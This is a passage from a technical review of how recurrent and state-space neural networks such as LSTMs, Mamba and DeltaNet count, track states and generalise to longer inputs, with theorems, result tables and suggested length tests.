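In 2024, Chang and Bisk tested S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6 on the same counting tasks as SRNs and LSTMs. All the networks trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols. The table shows their accuracy at positions 51 to 100, for the best of five runs with one, two and four layers.

| Network | Reporting the length | Counting modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SRN | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
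| LSTM | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| S4 | 96% / 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% / 100% |
| Mamba | 8% / 99.9% / 98% | 12% / 11% / 17% |
| RWKV-v6 | 29% / 31% / 94% | 8% / 11% / 13% |

Mamba and RWKV-v6 answered the modular task nearly perfectly up to position 50, apart from a one-layer Mamba at 92%. On longer strings they scored close to the guessing rate of about 10%, so almost nothing they had learned carried over. With enough layers, both did far better at reporting the length. The theory of saturated SRNs would suggest the reverse, since counting modulo 10 needs only ten states and reporting the length needs a new one for every symbol.

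The high scores for reporting the length were also inconsistent across runs. The median of the five runs was 49% for Mamba with two layers and 52% with four. Chang and Bisk report each run's best result from any point in training, which inflates the scores of all the networks.

Another of their tasks uses strings that mix ten kinds of symbol. At each position, the network has to output how many times the current symbol has appeared so far, which is never more than ten. The models ranked differently on this task. On the longer strings, RWKV-v6 scored 100% and Mamba at least 97%, while S4 reached only 73% with four layers. When the networks had to output these counts modulo 4, S4 scored 38%, Mamba 61% and RWKV-v6 83%, while SRNs and LSTMs scored 100%.

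S4's fixed matrix explains part of this. S4 can move its state around a cycle at every step, which is enough to count all symbols modulo 10, but it can't move the state only when a particular symbol arrives, as counting that symbol modulo 4 requires. The fixed matrix doesn't explain the weak score on the version without remainders, where adding would be enough.

Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer models' updates are less flexible because the models are designed to train in parallel. That can't be the full explanation, because S4 also trains in parallel and did well on both basic tasks. For modular counting, the important difference is which values the multiplier can take.

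### Why a positive multiplier cannot keep a parity bit

Suppose a model with one hidden number reads a string of 1's and has to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of them. Every input is the same, so a and b are constant and the update is h_t = a h_{t-1} + b. If a isn't negative, the state can't alternate, for the same reason as in an SRN unit with a positive recurrent weight. It approaches b/(1 - a) if a is below 1, and changes by b at every step if a is 1.

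In *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) prove that, at finite precision, no model whose multipliers act on each number separately and are never negative can recognise PARITY at every length, however many layers it has. Mamba is such a model. They also prove that the finite-state languages these models can handle are exactly the "star-free" ones, which never require a count modulo some number.

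When a = 1, the state holds the exact number of 1's, but the model may still be unable to tell whether that number is odd or even. The same paper proves that these models can count without limit, for instance on Dyck-1. But to get parity from a count, the output function would have to alternate between two answers at 1, 2, 3, 4 and every later number. A typical network layer can't do that, particularly since it first rescales the state to a standard size, which leaves the values for 1,000 and 1,001 nearly equal.

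As with the LSTM, whether a state-space model can count depends on its number format. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) shows that state-space models recognize only regular languages when their numbers have fixed width, and that they need unbounded precision to count.

Sarrof and colleagues then trained Mamba on 27 languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested it on strings of 51 to 100. It was perfect on the 11 star-free languages and poor on the finite-state languages that involve a remainder. On the nine languages that need a counter, it was perfect up to length 50, but its accuracy fell on longer strings, and fell more than that of transformers in an earlier study of the same languages. LSTMs handled all 27 languages.

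Sarrof and colleagues suggest that Mamba handles longer inputs more easily in star-free languages than in counting tasks because the values in its state stay within the range they had in training, whereas a counter has to exceed that range. Decay of the count may also contribute to the difficulty with counting. At each step, Mamba multiplies its state by the exponential of a negative number, which is below 1 unless rounding makes it exactly 1, so the count decays like that of an LSTM whose forget gate isn't saturated.

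### Negative and complex multipliers

Parity becomes easy once the multiplier may be negative. The state starts at 1, and each 1 in the input multiplies it by -1 and each 0 multiplies it by 1. The sign of the state then gives the parity of the number of 1s at any input length. On the input 110, for example, the state becomes -1, then 1, then 1.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) showed that existing models need only a small change to do this. Mamba multiplies its state by a number s between 0 and 1, and the modified version uses 2s - 1 instead, which lies between -1 and 1. DeltaNet multiplies the part of its state stored under the key k by 1 - β. Doubling β changes this factor to 1 - 2β, which can go down to -1. Neither change makes the model slower.

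The original and modified models were trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 40 to 256. Each score in the table is the best of three runs, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

| Model | Parity, original | Parity, modified | Modular arithmetic, original | Modular arithmetic, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

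Both models solved parity after the change, but only DeltaNet came close on modular arithmetic. When a real multiplier acts on one number and the symbol never changes, the state can at most alternate between two values. That is enough to count modulo 2 but not modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number other than a power of 2 takes a complex multiplier or, in a model with matrices, a matrix with a complex eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A complex one means that the matrix rotates.)

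A model can count modulo 3 by multiplying by a complex number of size 1 and angle 120°, because three multiplications lead back to the start. A matrix of real numbers can perform the same rotation. When 1 - 2β is -1, the modified DeltaNet reflects its state, and two reflections in mirrors 60° apart rotate it by 120°. DeltaNet makes only one reflection per item, so it needs two items or two layers to complete the rotation. A later model, DeltaProduct, makes several reflections per item.

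Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The versions that allowed negative multipliers trained as stably as those restricted to positive ones and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Negative multipliers also made DeltaNet better at predicting code and mathematics. Standard benchmarks are therefore a poor test of whether a model can keep a parity bit.

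Steifer describes one exception to the rule about signs, a Gated DeltaNet with only positive gates that tracks parity if the input gives every bit as two tokens. Grazzi and colleagues prove that two positive DeltaNet updates in a row still have no negative or complex eigenvalues, so Steifer's construction presumably depends on rounding, which means the update is not strictly affine.

### Errors that an affine update cannot remove

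An affine model with suitable multipliers can therefore represent a modular counter. Whether a trained model keeps its count over long inputs also depends on what happens to small errors. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves that affine models have a weakness in how they handle these errors that no choice of weights can fix.

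Suppose a model tracks a finite set of states and represents each by its own point in the space of hidden states. Take a series of inputs that brings every state back to itself, such as two 1's for parity or six 1's for counting modulo 6. Each update is affine, so the whole series has an affine effect, F(h) = Ah + c. If the model is exact, F leaves the point of every state where it is. For the points p and q of any two states, this gives

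A(p - q) = F(p) - F(q) = p - q

so the matrix A leaves the difference between the two points unchanged. Now let an error e push the hidden state from p some way towards q. Since e is a multiple of p - q, A leaves it unchanged too, and

F(p + e) = F(p) + Ae = p + e

The error is exactly as large as before. The same is true of every error along the directions that separate the states, which are the errors that can turn one state into another. Chung and colleagues extend the proof to models that represent each tracked state with a group of hidden states, as long as the groups have different averages.

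A graph can illustrate the theorem when the hidden state is a single number. Fixed points are where a function's graph meets the diagonal, the line on which output equals input. The graph of an affine function is a straight line, so if it meets the diagonal twice, it must be the diagonal itself. The curve of tanh(2h) meets the diagonal three times and is nearly flat at the two outer points, so errors shrink there.

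An affine model doesn't have to fail because of this. A parity tracker that multiplies by exactly 1 or -1 makes no errors that need correcting. The modified Mamba can reach these values by rounding, much as an LSTM's gates do. The matrix for a 120° rotation, however, contains √3/2, which a floating-point format can only approximate.

Trained models are rarely exact. Let η be the average error that a model adds each time the inputs bring it back to the same state, and let M be the smallest distance between the points of two states, both measured as the output layer sees them. If M stays constant and the errors mostly point the same way, they add up, and the model becomes unreliable once the total reaches about half of M. This happens after roughly

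T ≈ M / (2η)

returns. If M is 1 and η is 0.002, for instance, the model lasts for about 250 returns. When it counts a repeated symbol modulo 6, that is 1,500 symbols.

### How far thirteen models kept track

Chung and colleagues tested this on three tasks, in which the model has to answer after every item. In the first, the model reads random bits and gives their parity. In the second, it reads random numbers from 0 to 5 and gives their sum modulo 6. In the third, every item is a rearrangement of three objects, and the model gives the combined effect of all rearrangements so far. The third task has six possible answers, like the second, but the order of the items matters.

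Training began with sequences of two items and went up to 60. The test sequences had 100 to 1,000 items, and a model passed a length if at least 90% of its answers were correct. For every model, task and depth, the team tried 81 combinations of settings and random seeds and kept the best. The table gives the longest length each model passed with one layer and with two. A dash means the model never mastered the training lengths.

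| Model | Affine? | Parity | Sum modulo 6 | Rearrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRN with tanh | no | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated network | no | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Token-gated network | yes | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Mamba | yes | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | yes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
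| Mamba-3 (complex multipliers) | yes | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet (with negative eigenvalues) | yes | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct (with negative eigenvalues) | yes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |

The SRN passed every test, and at its best settings it did so with all three random seeds. Mamba never handled inputs longer than those in training. Results for the other affine models varied widely, even between seeds. For example, the two-layer token-gated network reached 1,000 on rearrangements but averaged only 467.

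The token-gated and state-gated networks both multiply the old state by a full matrix and then by a gate, and neither applies a squashing function to the result. They differ only in that the token-gated network computes its gate from the current item alone, while the state-gated network also uses the old state. Including the old state in the gate's input makes the update non-affine, and this change was enough for the state-gated network to pass every test.

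Mamba with negative multipliers can't count modulo 6 at every length, by the theorem of Grazzi and colleagues, because its multipliers are real. Yet it kept track for 200 items, while Gated DeltaProduct, which has far more freedom in its updates, reached only 400. What an architecture can represent is therefore a poor guide to how far a trained model keeps track.

Parity is the weakest of the three tests. The update that swaps the two parity states also reverses the direction of any error, and the next swap reverses it again. The error never goes away, but parity tolerates larger errors than a test with more states. If the states are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, an error must exceed 1 to confuse one state with another when there are two states, but only 0.5 when there are six. This may be why four of the affine models in the table reached 1,000 on parity while none did on sums modulo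 6.

### What happens to a disturbed state

To observe errors directly, Chung and colleagues added a little random noise to the hidden state of one-layer networks after 20 items of the rearrangement task. They compared each run with an undisturbed run on the same input. In the SRN, the difference shrank to about five millionths of its original size, roughly the level of 32-bit rounding errors. In the state-gated network, it shrank to about 40 millionths.

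The disturbance also shrank in Mamba, to about a quarter of its original size by item 60, but this was not correction, because Mamba's multipliers shrink everything in the state, including the differences between the states it must distinguish. In the token-gated network, the disturbance had grown by a factor of about 400 billion by item 500, but the network still passed up to that point because the distances between its states grew as well.

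The size of the errors therefore matters relative to the distance between states. Chung and colleagues measured this ratio in 107 runs on the rearrangement task. The point at which it rose above one half predicted the length at which the run failed well (a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales). Most runs lasted somewhat longer than the estimate allows and failed when the ratio was near 1. This is good evidence that affine models fail because their states blur into each other. It doesn't test the formula for T itself, since nobody can read the drift η off a trained model.

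A further experiment kept the SRN's design but replaced its tanh. With a ReLU, or with functions that take the larger or smaller of two numbers, the network still reached 1,000 on rearrangements. With no function in tanh's place, or with one that only rescales the whole state to a standard size, it never mastered the training lengths. So to correct errors, the update has to respond differently in different parts of the state space, so that it can pull towards several points at once, but it doesn't have to squash the state.

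### Correcting errors and counting without limit

These results suggest that squashing can also help an SRN. The tanh function merges neighbouring counts in a long string of a's, but it also pulls a disturbed state back to the nearest of a few fixed positions. In modular counting, this keeps the count correct however long the input is.

The same pull limits how many counts a unit can hold. Each count needs its own range of width 2ε to tolerate an error of up to ε in either direction. The interval from -1 to 1 has room for only 1/ε such ranges, so a unit that tolerates errors of 0.01 can hold at most 100 counts. With d units, the limit rises to (1/ε)^d, which is still finite. A bounded memory that tolerates a fixed amount of error is a finite automaton, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

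An additive memory has the opposite problem. It has room for any count, but the argument about return series also applies to it. The pair returns every count to its starting value, so an exact affine counter can't shrink an error. El-Naggar and colleagues proved that a linear bracket counter needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, which reflects the same fact, since a smaller weight would shrink the count along with the errors.

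An LSTM isn't an affine model, since its gates depend on the hidden state. But a cell that counts with saturated gates adds a fixed amount to its old value, so any error in that value stays. This is one reason its count drifts. Other cells in the same LSTM can replace their values at each step, as an SRN does, and so track a finite set of states without accumulating errors. Having both kinds of memory may explain why the LSTM did well at both kinds of counting in the comparisons by Chang and Bisk and by Sarrof and colleagues.

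This conflict between room and correction is a tendency of common designs and not a theorem about all networks. A memory that rounds to the nearest whole number after each addition has both, since it can grow without limit and removes any error below one half. Even a smooth function can do this. Take the update

h_t = h_{t-1} + 1 - sin(2πh_{t-1}) / 2π

The sine is zero at whole numbers, so the update adds exactly 1 there. Starting from 3.1, it gives about 4.006 and then 5.000002, so the error almost disappears within two steps. The same happens starting from 1,003.1.

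Such a counter would be hard to learn. Its slope is zero at every whole number, so a gradient passing through many steps vanishes. Rounding has the same problem in a more extreme form. The counter also isn't affine, so a computer can't merge its steps in the way that made the newer models fast to train. Chung and colleagues see two ways forward for tracking states over long inputs. One is to use recent methods for training non-affine recurrent networks in parallel, and the other is to build models that mix affine layers with attention or with non-affine layers.

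## What do counting limits imply for inputs longer than those seen in training?

A network with a counting limit may still handle inputs of any length if the task doesn't require unbounded counting. Whether the limit matters depends first on what the network has to remember as the input grows.

### Three kinds of task

*Finite-state tasks* require the same few states at every input length; PARITY, for example, requires two. *Counting tasks*, such as recognising a^n b^n, require a count that grows with the input. *Content tasks* require remembering the symbols themselves, in order. To copy a string of n bits, for example, a network must reach a different state for each of the 2^n possible strings, because two strings that led to the same state would produce the same output.

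| Task | Kind | States needed after 1,000 symbols | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | finite-state | 2 | 1 |
| Counting the a's in a^n b^n | counting | 1,001 | 10 |
| Copying a binary string | content | 2^1000 | 1,000 |

A hidden state of 128 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 4,096 bits in total, which is far more than any count will need but too few to hold a random string of 5,000 bits. Limited memory is therefore a practical problem for copying but almost never for counting. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while a fixed-size state limits how much any recurrent model can copy. They also found that pretrained transformers copy and retrieve information from their input far better than state-space models do. Adding a counter would not close this gap, for the same reason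 that no real-time counter machine recognises palindromes.

### Failures that a missing counter can't explain

Finite-state tasks don't require unlimited counting, so a network's inability to count without limit can't explain why it fails on long inputs in these tasks. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) report many such failures. They trained several architectures on 21 finite-state tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on five of the tasks.

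| Task | SRN | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 100% | 100% | 53.4% | 100% |
| Position on a five-step cycle | 100% | 60.3% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Brackets at most 12 deep | 92.7% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 96.0% |
| Remembering the first symbol, out of two | 82.2% | 100% | 52.4% | 100% |
| Remembering the first symbol, out of four | 61.4% | 100% | 30.1% | 100% |

The LSTM counts better than the SRN but did much worse on the cycle task. It averaged 90% on that task in the comparison by Butoi and colleagues, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up. The SRN, however, often failed to retain the first symbol. A tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2 can hold one bit for as long as the input lasts, so the failure comes from training rather than capacity. Vanishing gradients are a likely cause, because the answer depends on the symbol furthest from it.

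The log-depth unit shortens that distance. It merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then keeps merging the results in pairs, using the same learned function each time. A string of 500 symbols takes nine rounds, and the first and last symbols go through the same number. The unit scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks. It scored lower on the other three, which involved brackets nested at most 6, 8 and 12 deep.

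Recognising brackets nested at most 12 deep requires counting only to 12. A finite automaton needs 14 states to do this, one for each count from 0 to 12 and one for rejected strings. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, prove that strings of up to 2n - 2 symbols are enough to identify any automaton with n states, or 26 symbols here. Training strings of up to 40 brackets should therefore be long enough. But the proof assumes a learner that sees every string of up to 26 symbols, about 134 million of them, and then picks the smallest automaton that fits, whereas a network trained by gradient descent sees only a sample of strings and does not search for the smallest automaton.

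Pert and colleagues found that some bracket combinations common in long strings are rare in short ones. Training on longer strings helped. The log-depth unit reached 100% on depth 6 when trained on lengths up to 60, and at least 99.9% on depths 8 and 12 when trained on lengths up to 100.

No formula like 2n - 2 exists for context-free grammars, which can generate a^n b^n and Dyck-1. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of a grammar's size gives a sufficient training length for every context-free grammar. These grammars can also generate far more complicated languages, so the result doesn't mean that a^n b^n itself is hard to learn.

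### How training can find a finite automaton

Gradient descent sometimes finds a solution that works at every length. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units to give the parity of every binary string of up to 10 symbols. The trained network then worked on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They followed the network's states during training. At first the network gave each training string its own state, in a branching tree. Once it fitted the training data, states began to merge, until only finitely many were left and the network generalised to all lengths at once. They attribute the merging to the output function being continuous. If two strings need the same outputs now and after any continuation, moving their states closer together tends to correct the output for whichever is still wrong. In one experiment,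 all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future output. The theory also predicts that merging requires enough data and small initial weights, which is consistent with only some networks generalising this way.

Merging states works well for parity, but it could harm a network that has to count. Suppose the training data for a^n b^n contain all strings of up to 40 symbols. A string that starts with 21 or 22 a's can't be completed within 40 symbols, so the network doesn't need to distinguish these two counts to fit the data. If it merges their states, it is still right on every training string but wrong on longer ones.

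### From "cannot count" to "cannot generalise"

The argument that a network will fail on longer inputs because it can't count needs three premises.

1. The network can't keep an unlimited count.
2. The task requires one.
3. The test inputs take the count past the highest value that the network can hold.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first is true of every network that stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, including an LSTM, so we can't use it alone to predict how a particular architecture will behave. It is informative only when we calculate the counting limit for particular weights and a particular number format. For example, the limit is about 36 for the SRN unit that adds 0.1 per symbol in 32-bit arithmetic.

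The second premise is false for every finite-state task, including some that look like counting, such as checking brackets when the nesting depth is limited.

The third premise often fails in practice, because the limit is on how high the network can count, not on how long the input is. A file with a million brackets that never nest more than 50 deep requires counting only to 50, which an SRN with one unit per count can do exactly.

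All three premises hold for the GRU in the zigzag test by El-Naggar and colleagues when the count rises to 500, so a limited count explains its failure there.

A network that can count may still fail to generalise to longer inputs, as the LSTMs did on strings of 1,000 brackets. Drift is part of the reason, but there is also a more general reason.

### Short inputs may leave the rule open

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, consider a learner whose answers depend on the value of a count or a position. Longer inputs produce values that never occurred in training. A second learner could answer differently at those new values and behave identically everywhere else. The two agree on every training example, so the examples provide no basis for choosing between them, and a large network could end up as either. For example, a network that has learned to report lengths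 up to 50 might output 7 for every longer string and still be consistent with its training data.

A counter machine for a^n b^n avoids this problem because it checks only whether its counter is at zero. This check has the same two possible outcomes at every length, so short strings already contain every situation the machine will meet. Exact counting may therefore be enough to generalise on a^n b^n but not on length reporting.

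When an LSTM counts in steps of 1, its output tanh saturates, so the gates receive almost the same value at a count of 20 as at 2,000. With much smaller steps, the hidden state keeps taking new values as the count grows, and training on short strings doesn't determine how the gates should respond to them.

He and Wu built a machine around this idea. Its memory uses rings whose lengths share no common factor, like those that let 23 SRN units count to 840. A learned controller turns the rings but doesn't receive their positions as input. It can only retrieve what it recorded the last time the rings were in the same position. To reverse a string, it turns the rings forward for each symbol it reads and backward for each symbol it writes.

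The machine was trained on strings of at most five symbols and then fitted with larger rings. It reversed a string of a million symbols without error. This shows that a rule learned from very short strings can hold for far longer ones, but He and Wu designed the memory by hand, so the result does not show that ordinary training would find one like it.

### States that training never visits

On long inputs, the states of recurrent language models also take on values they never had in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, propose that this is why the models fail on such inputs. They examined versions of Mamba-2 trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). In the smallest version, the values in the state were spread almost twice as widely at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

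One of their experiments rules out capacity as the cause. They saved copies of another Mamba-2 model, with 85 million parameters, at several points in its training. The earlier copies predicted well on text longer than the training length, but those saved after the model had trained on more than 7.5 times the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for its size did not. All the copies had the same architecture, so a limit on what it can represent can't explain the difference.

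In a second experiment, they trained finished models for 100 more steps and changed only the state from which each text began.

| Starting state in the extra training | Effect on texts longer than 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement in the model with 370 million parameters, no fix for those with 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Noise with the average and spread of real final states | large improvement in the two smaller models, no fix for the largest |
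| The final state from a different text | all three models work up to 32,000 tokens |
| The final state from the previous part of the same text | all three models work up to 32,000 tokens |

The models generalised better when their starting states were closer to those that long texts produce. Training for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, with each text starting from another text's final state was enough for them to generalise to 128,000 tokens without training on any long texts.

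This remedy probably does little for exact counting. After the extra training, the spread of the state hardly changed with position, whereas a state that holds a growing count has to keep changing. Predicting ordinary text rarely depends on such a count. Copying improved but stayed poor, as a model trained on strings of 50 to 100 symbols got 27% of the characters right at length 300 without the remedy and 47% with it.

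### Two tests from 2026 on tasks with few states

Even a memory that grows with the input doesn't guarantee generalisation on a finite-state task. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent Transformers in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* These models apply the same block of layers repeatedly, in this case once for every operation in the input, and attention gives them access to the whole input each time.

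In the task, five people hold balls of five different colours and swap them in pairs, and the model has to say who holds which ball at the end. The balls can be arranged in only 120 ways. The models trained on 2 to 10 swaps. The table shows how often they got all five balls right, averaged over three runs.

| Number of swaps | Recurrent Transformer | Ordinary Transformer with similar computation | Larger recurrent Transformer |
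|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 19 | 90.6% | 28.1% | 99.4% |
| 20 to 40 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| 40 to 80 | 0.1% | about 0% | 0.2% |

Recurrence helped on inputs up to about three times the training length and made no difference beyond that. The errors seem to come from the computation breaking down at these lengths rather than from a small, constant risk at each swap. With a constant risk, 90.6% accuracy at about 15 swaps would correspond to about 82% at 30, but the small model scored 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps.

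The format of the input mattered as much as the architecture. The recurrent model scored 90.6% when each swap was a single token and the input had no position numbers. Adding the usual encoding of absolute positions reduced this to 18.0%, and also writing each swap as a short sentence reduced it to 0.3%, although both versions were perfect on 2 to 10 swaps. This fits He and Wu's argument, because absolute positions take new values in longer inputs. Running the block 25% more often at test time raised one model's score on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but scores on 40 to 80 swaps stayed low with any amount of extra computation.

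*On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (Madan, Haresh and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of switches joined by arrows. The model follows the arrows and tracks a position that can be 0, 1 or 2. An unpressed switch moves the position one step, and a pressed switch reverses the direction of later steps, so there are six combinations of position and direction. Training pictures had 2 to 10 switches, and test pictures had up to 20.

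When every architecture received the same series of small image crops, only the non-linear recurrent networks generalised, while Transformers, Mamba and xLSTM (a recent relative of the LSTM) did not. This agrees with the text experiments in which tanh networks kept track of a few states for 1,000 items, though 20 switches is a much weaker test.

The same recurrent network also failed beyond 10 switches on a parity version of the task when it saw the whole picture at every step. Madan and colleagues suggest that seeing the whole picture lets it learn shortcuts that work only for small numbers of switches. They conclude that recurrence and local views are both necessary. The recurrence may not have to go through the input one item at a time, since the log-depth units solve similar tasks on text by merging pairs.

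On a third task, finding a target object among more distractors than in training, a large pretrained vision-language model clearly beat the recurrent network. A network that checks objects one at a time has to remember only whether it has found the target, so the recurrent network probably did worse because it searched the picture poorly, not because of its memory.

### External memory and tools

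A model can also store its count, or the content itself, outside the hidden state. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a recurrent model that reads its input and then sends commands to a tool.

The finite-precision model is a finite automaton, and it remains one when combined with a tool that has finitely many states and a finite set of commands and replies. A tool that stores a number from 0 to 999 adds the equivalent of about ten bits of hidden state. A tool that stores whole numbers exactly doesn't drift, which is an important practical advantage that the theorem doesn't capture because it concerns only what the combination can compute.

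With an endless tape, a model that can read the current cell, write to it and move one cell left or right can compute anything a Turing machine can. Without the tape, a model needs at least 2^n states to check whether two strings of n bits are equal. With it, one small controller works for every n. The controller marks the first unchecked bit of one string, stores whether it was 0 or 1, moves to the matching bit of the other string and compares them. Because the tape holds everything that grows with n, the controller only has to hold a few states reliably, which a squashed network does well.

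The result depends on generous assumptions. The tape already contains the input when the commands begin, never runs out and makes no errors. The model may take any number of steps, so this isn't real-time computation. The proof for state-space models also requires the update to depend on the symbol the tool just returned. Zubić and colleagues leave open how much a counter or a stack would add, and they make no claim about what models would learn in training.

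Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, trained recurrent models to use such a memory. The models could place pointers in the text, move them one token at a time and read the tokens there. Each training example spelled out every step of long addition or multiplication, including the memory commands. After training on numbers of up to 5 digits, Mamba and LSTM networks added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Versions that had no such memory, or could call it only once, hardly generalised to longer numbers.

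The GRU's results are the most relevant to counting. It trained on multiplying numbers of up to 10 digits by numbers of one or two digits, and then multiplied a 500-digit number by a single digit without error. A GRU can't count to 500 reliably, but it didn't need to here because the pointer marked its position. At the next length tested, its accuracy was 5% or less. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the number of moves doubles with each added disc, the LSTM and GRU did not generalize beyond the 8 discs used in training.

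### What to test

Anyone who relies on a recurrent model for long inputs should test it well beyond its training length. Testing at ten or a hundred times that length is more informative than testing at twice, because passing a^n b^n at a given n shows only that the amount the model's counter rises on each a matches the amount it falls on each b to within roughly one part in n.

Recording where the network first fails, separately for each training run, is more useful than reporting average accuracy. Judged by that average, the GRU that multiplied 500-digit numbers would have looked perfect or useless, depending on which lengths the test included.

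| Change in the test | What a change in the first failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Longer strings with the same low count, such as()() | errors that build up with every symbol, or states that training never visited |
| Higher counts in strings of the same length | a ceiling or a leak in the count |
| The same weights in a format with more bits | rounding, and not the learned weights |

The number format should also be the one the finished system will use, because converting to a format with fewer bits can make a counter stop at a lower count.

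Another test needs only one long input. The network reads a long balanced string of brackets, then continues from the resulting state with short strings whose correct answers are known. A balanced string returns the count to zero, so the network's answers should be the same as from a fresh start. If they differ, the network's behaviour depends on how much it has read as well as on how many brackets are open.
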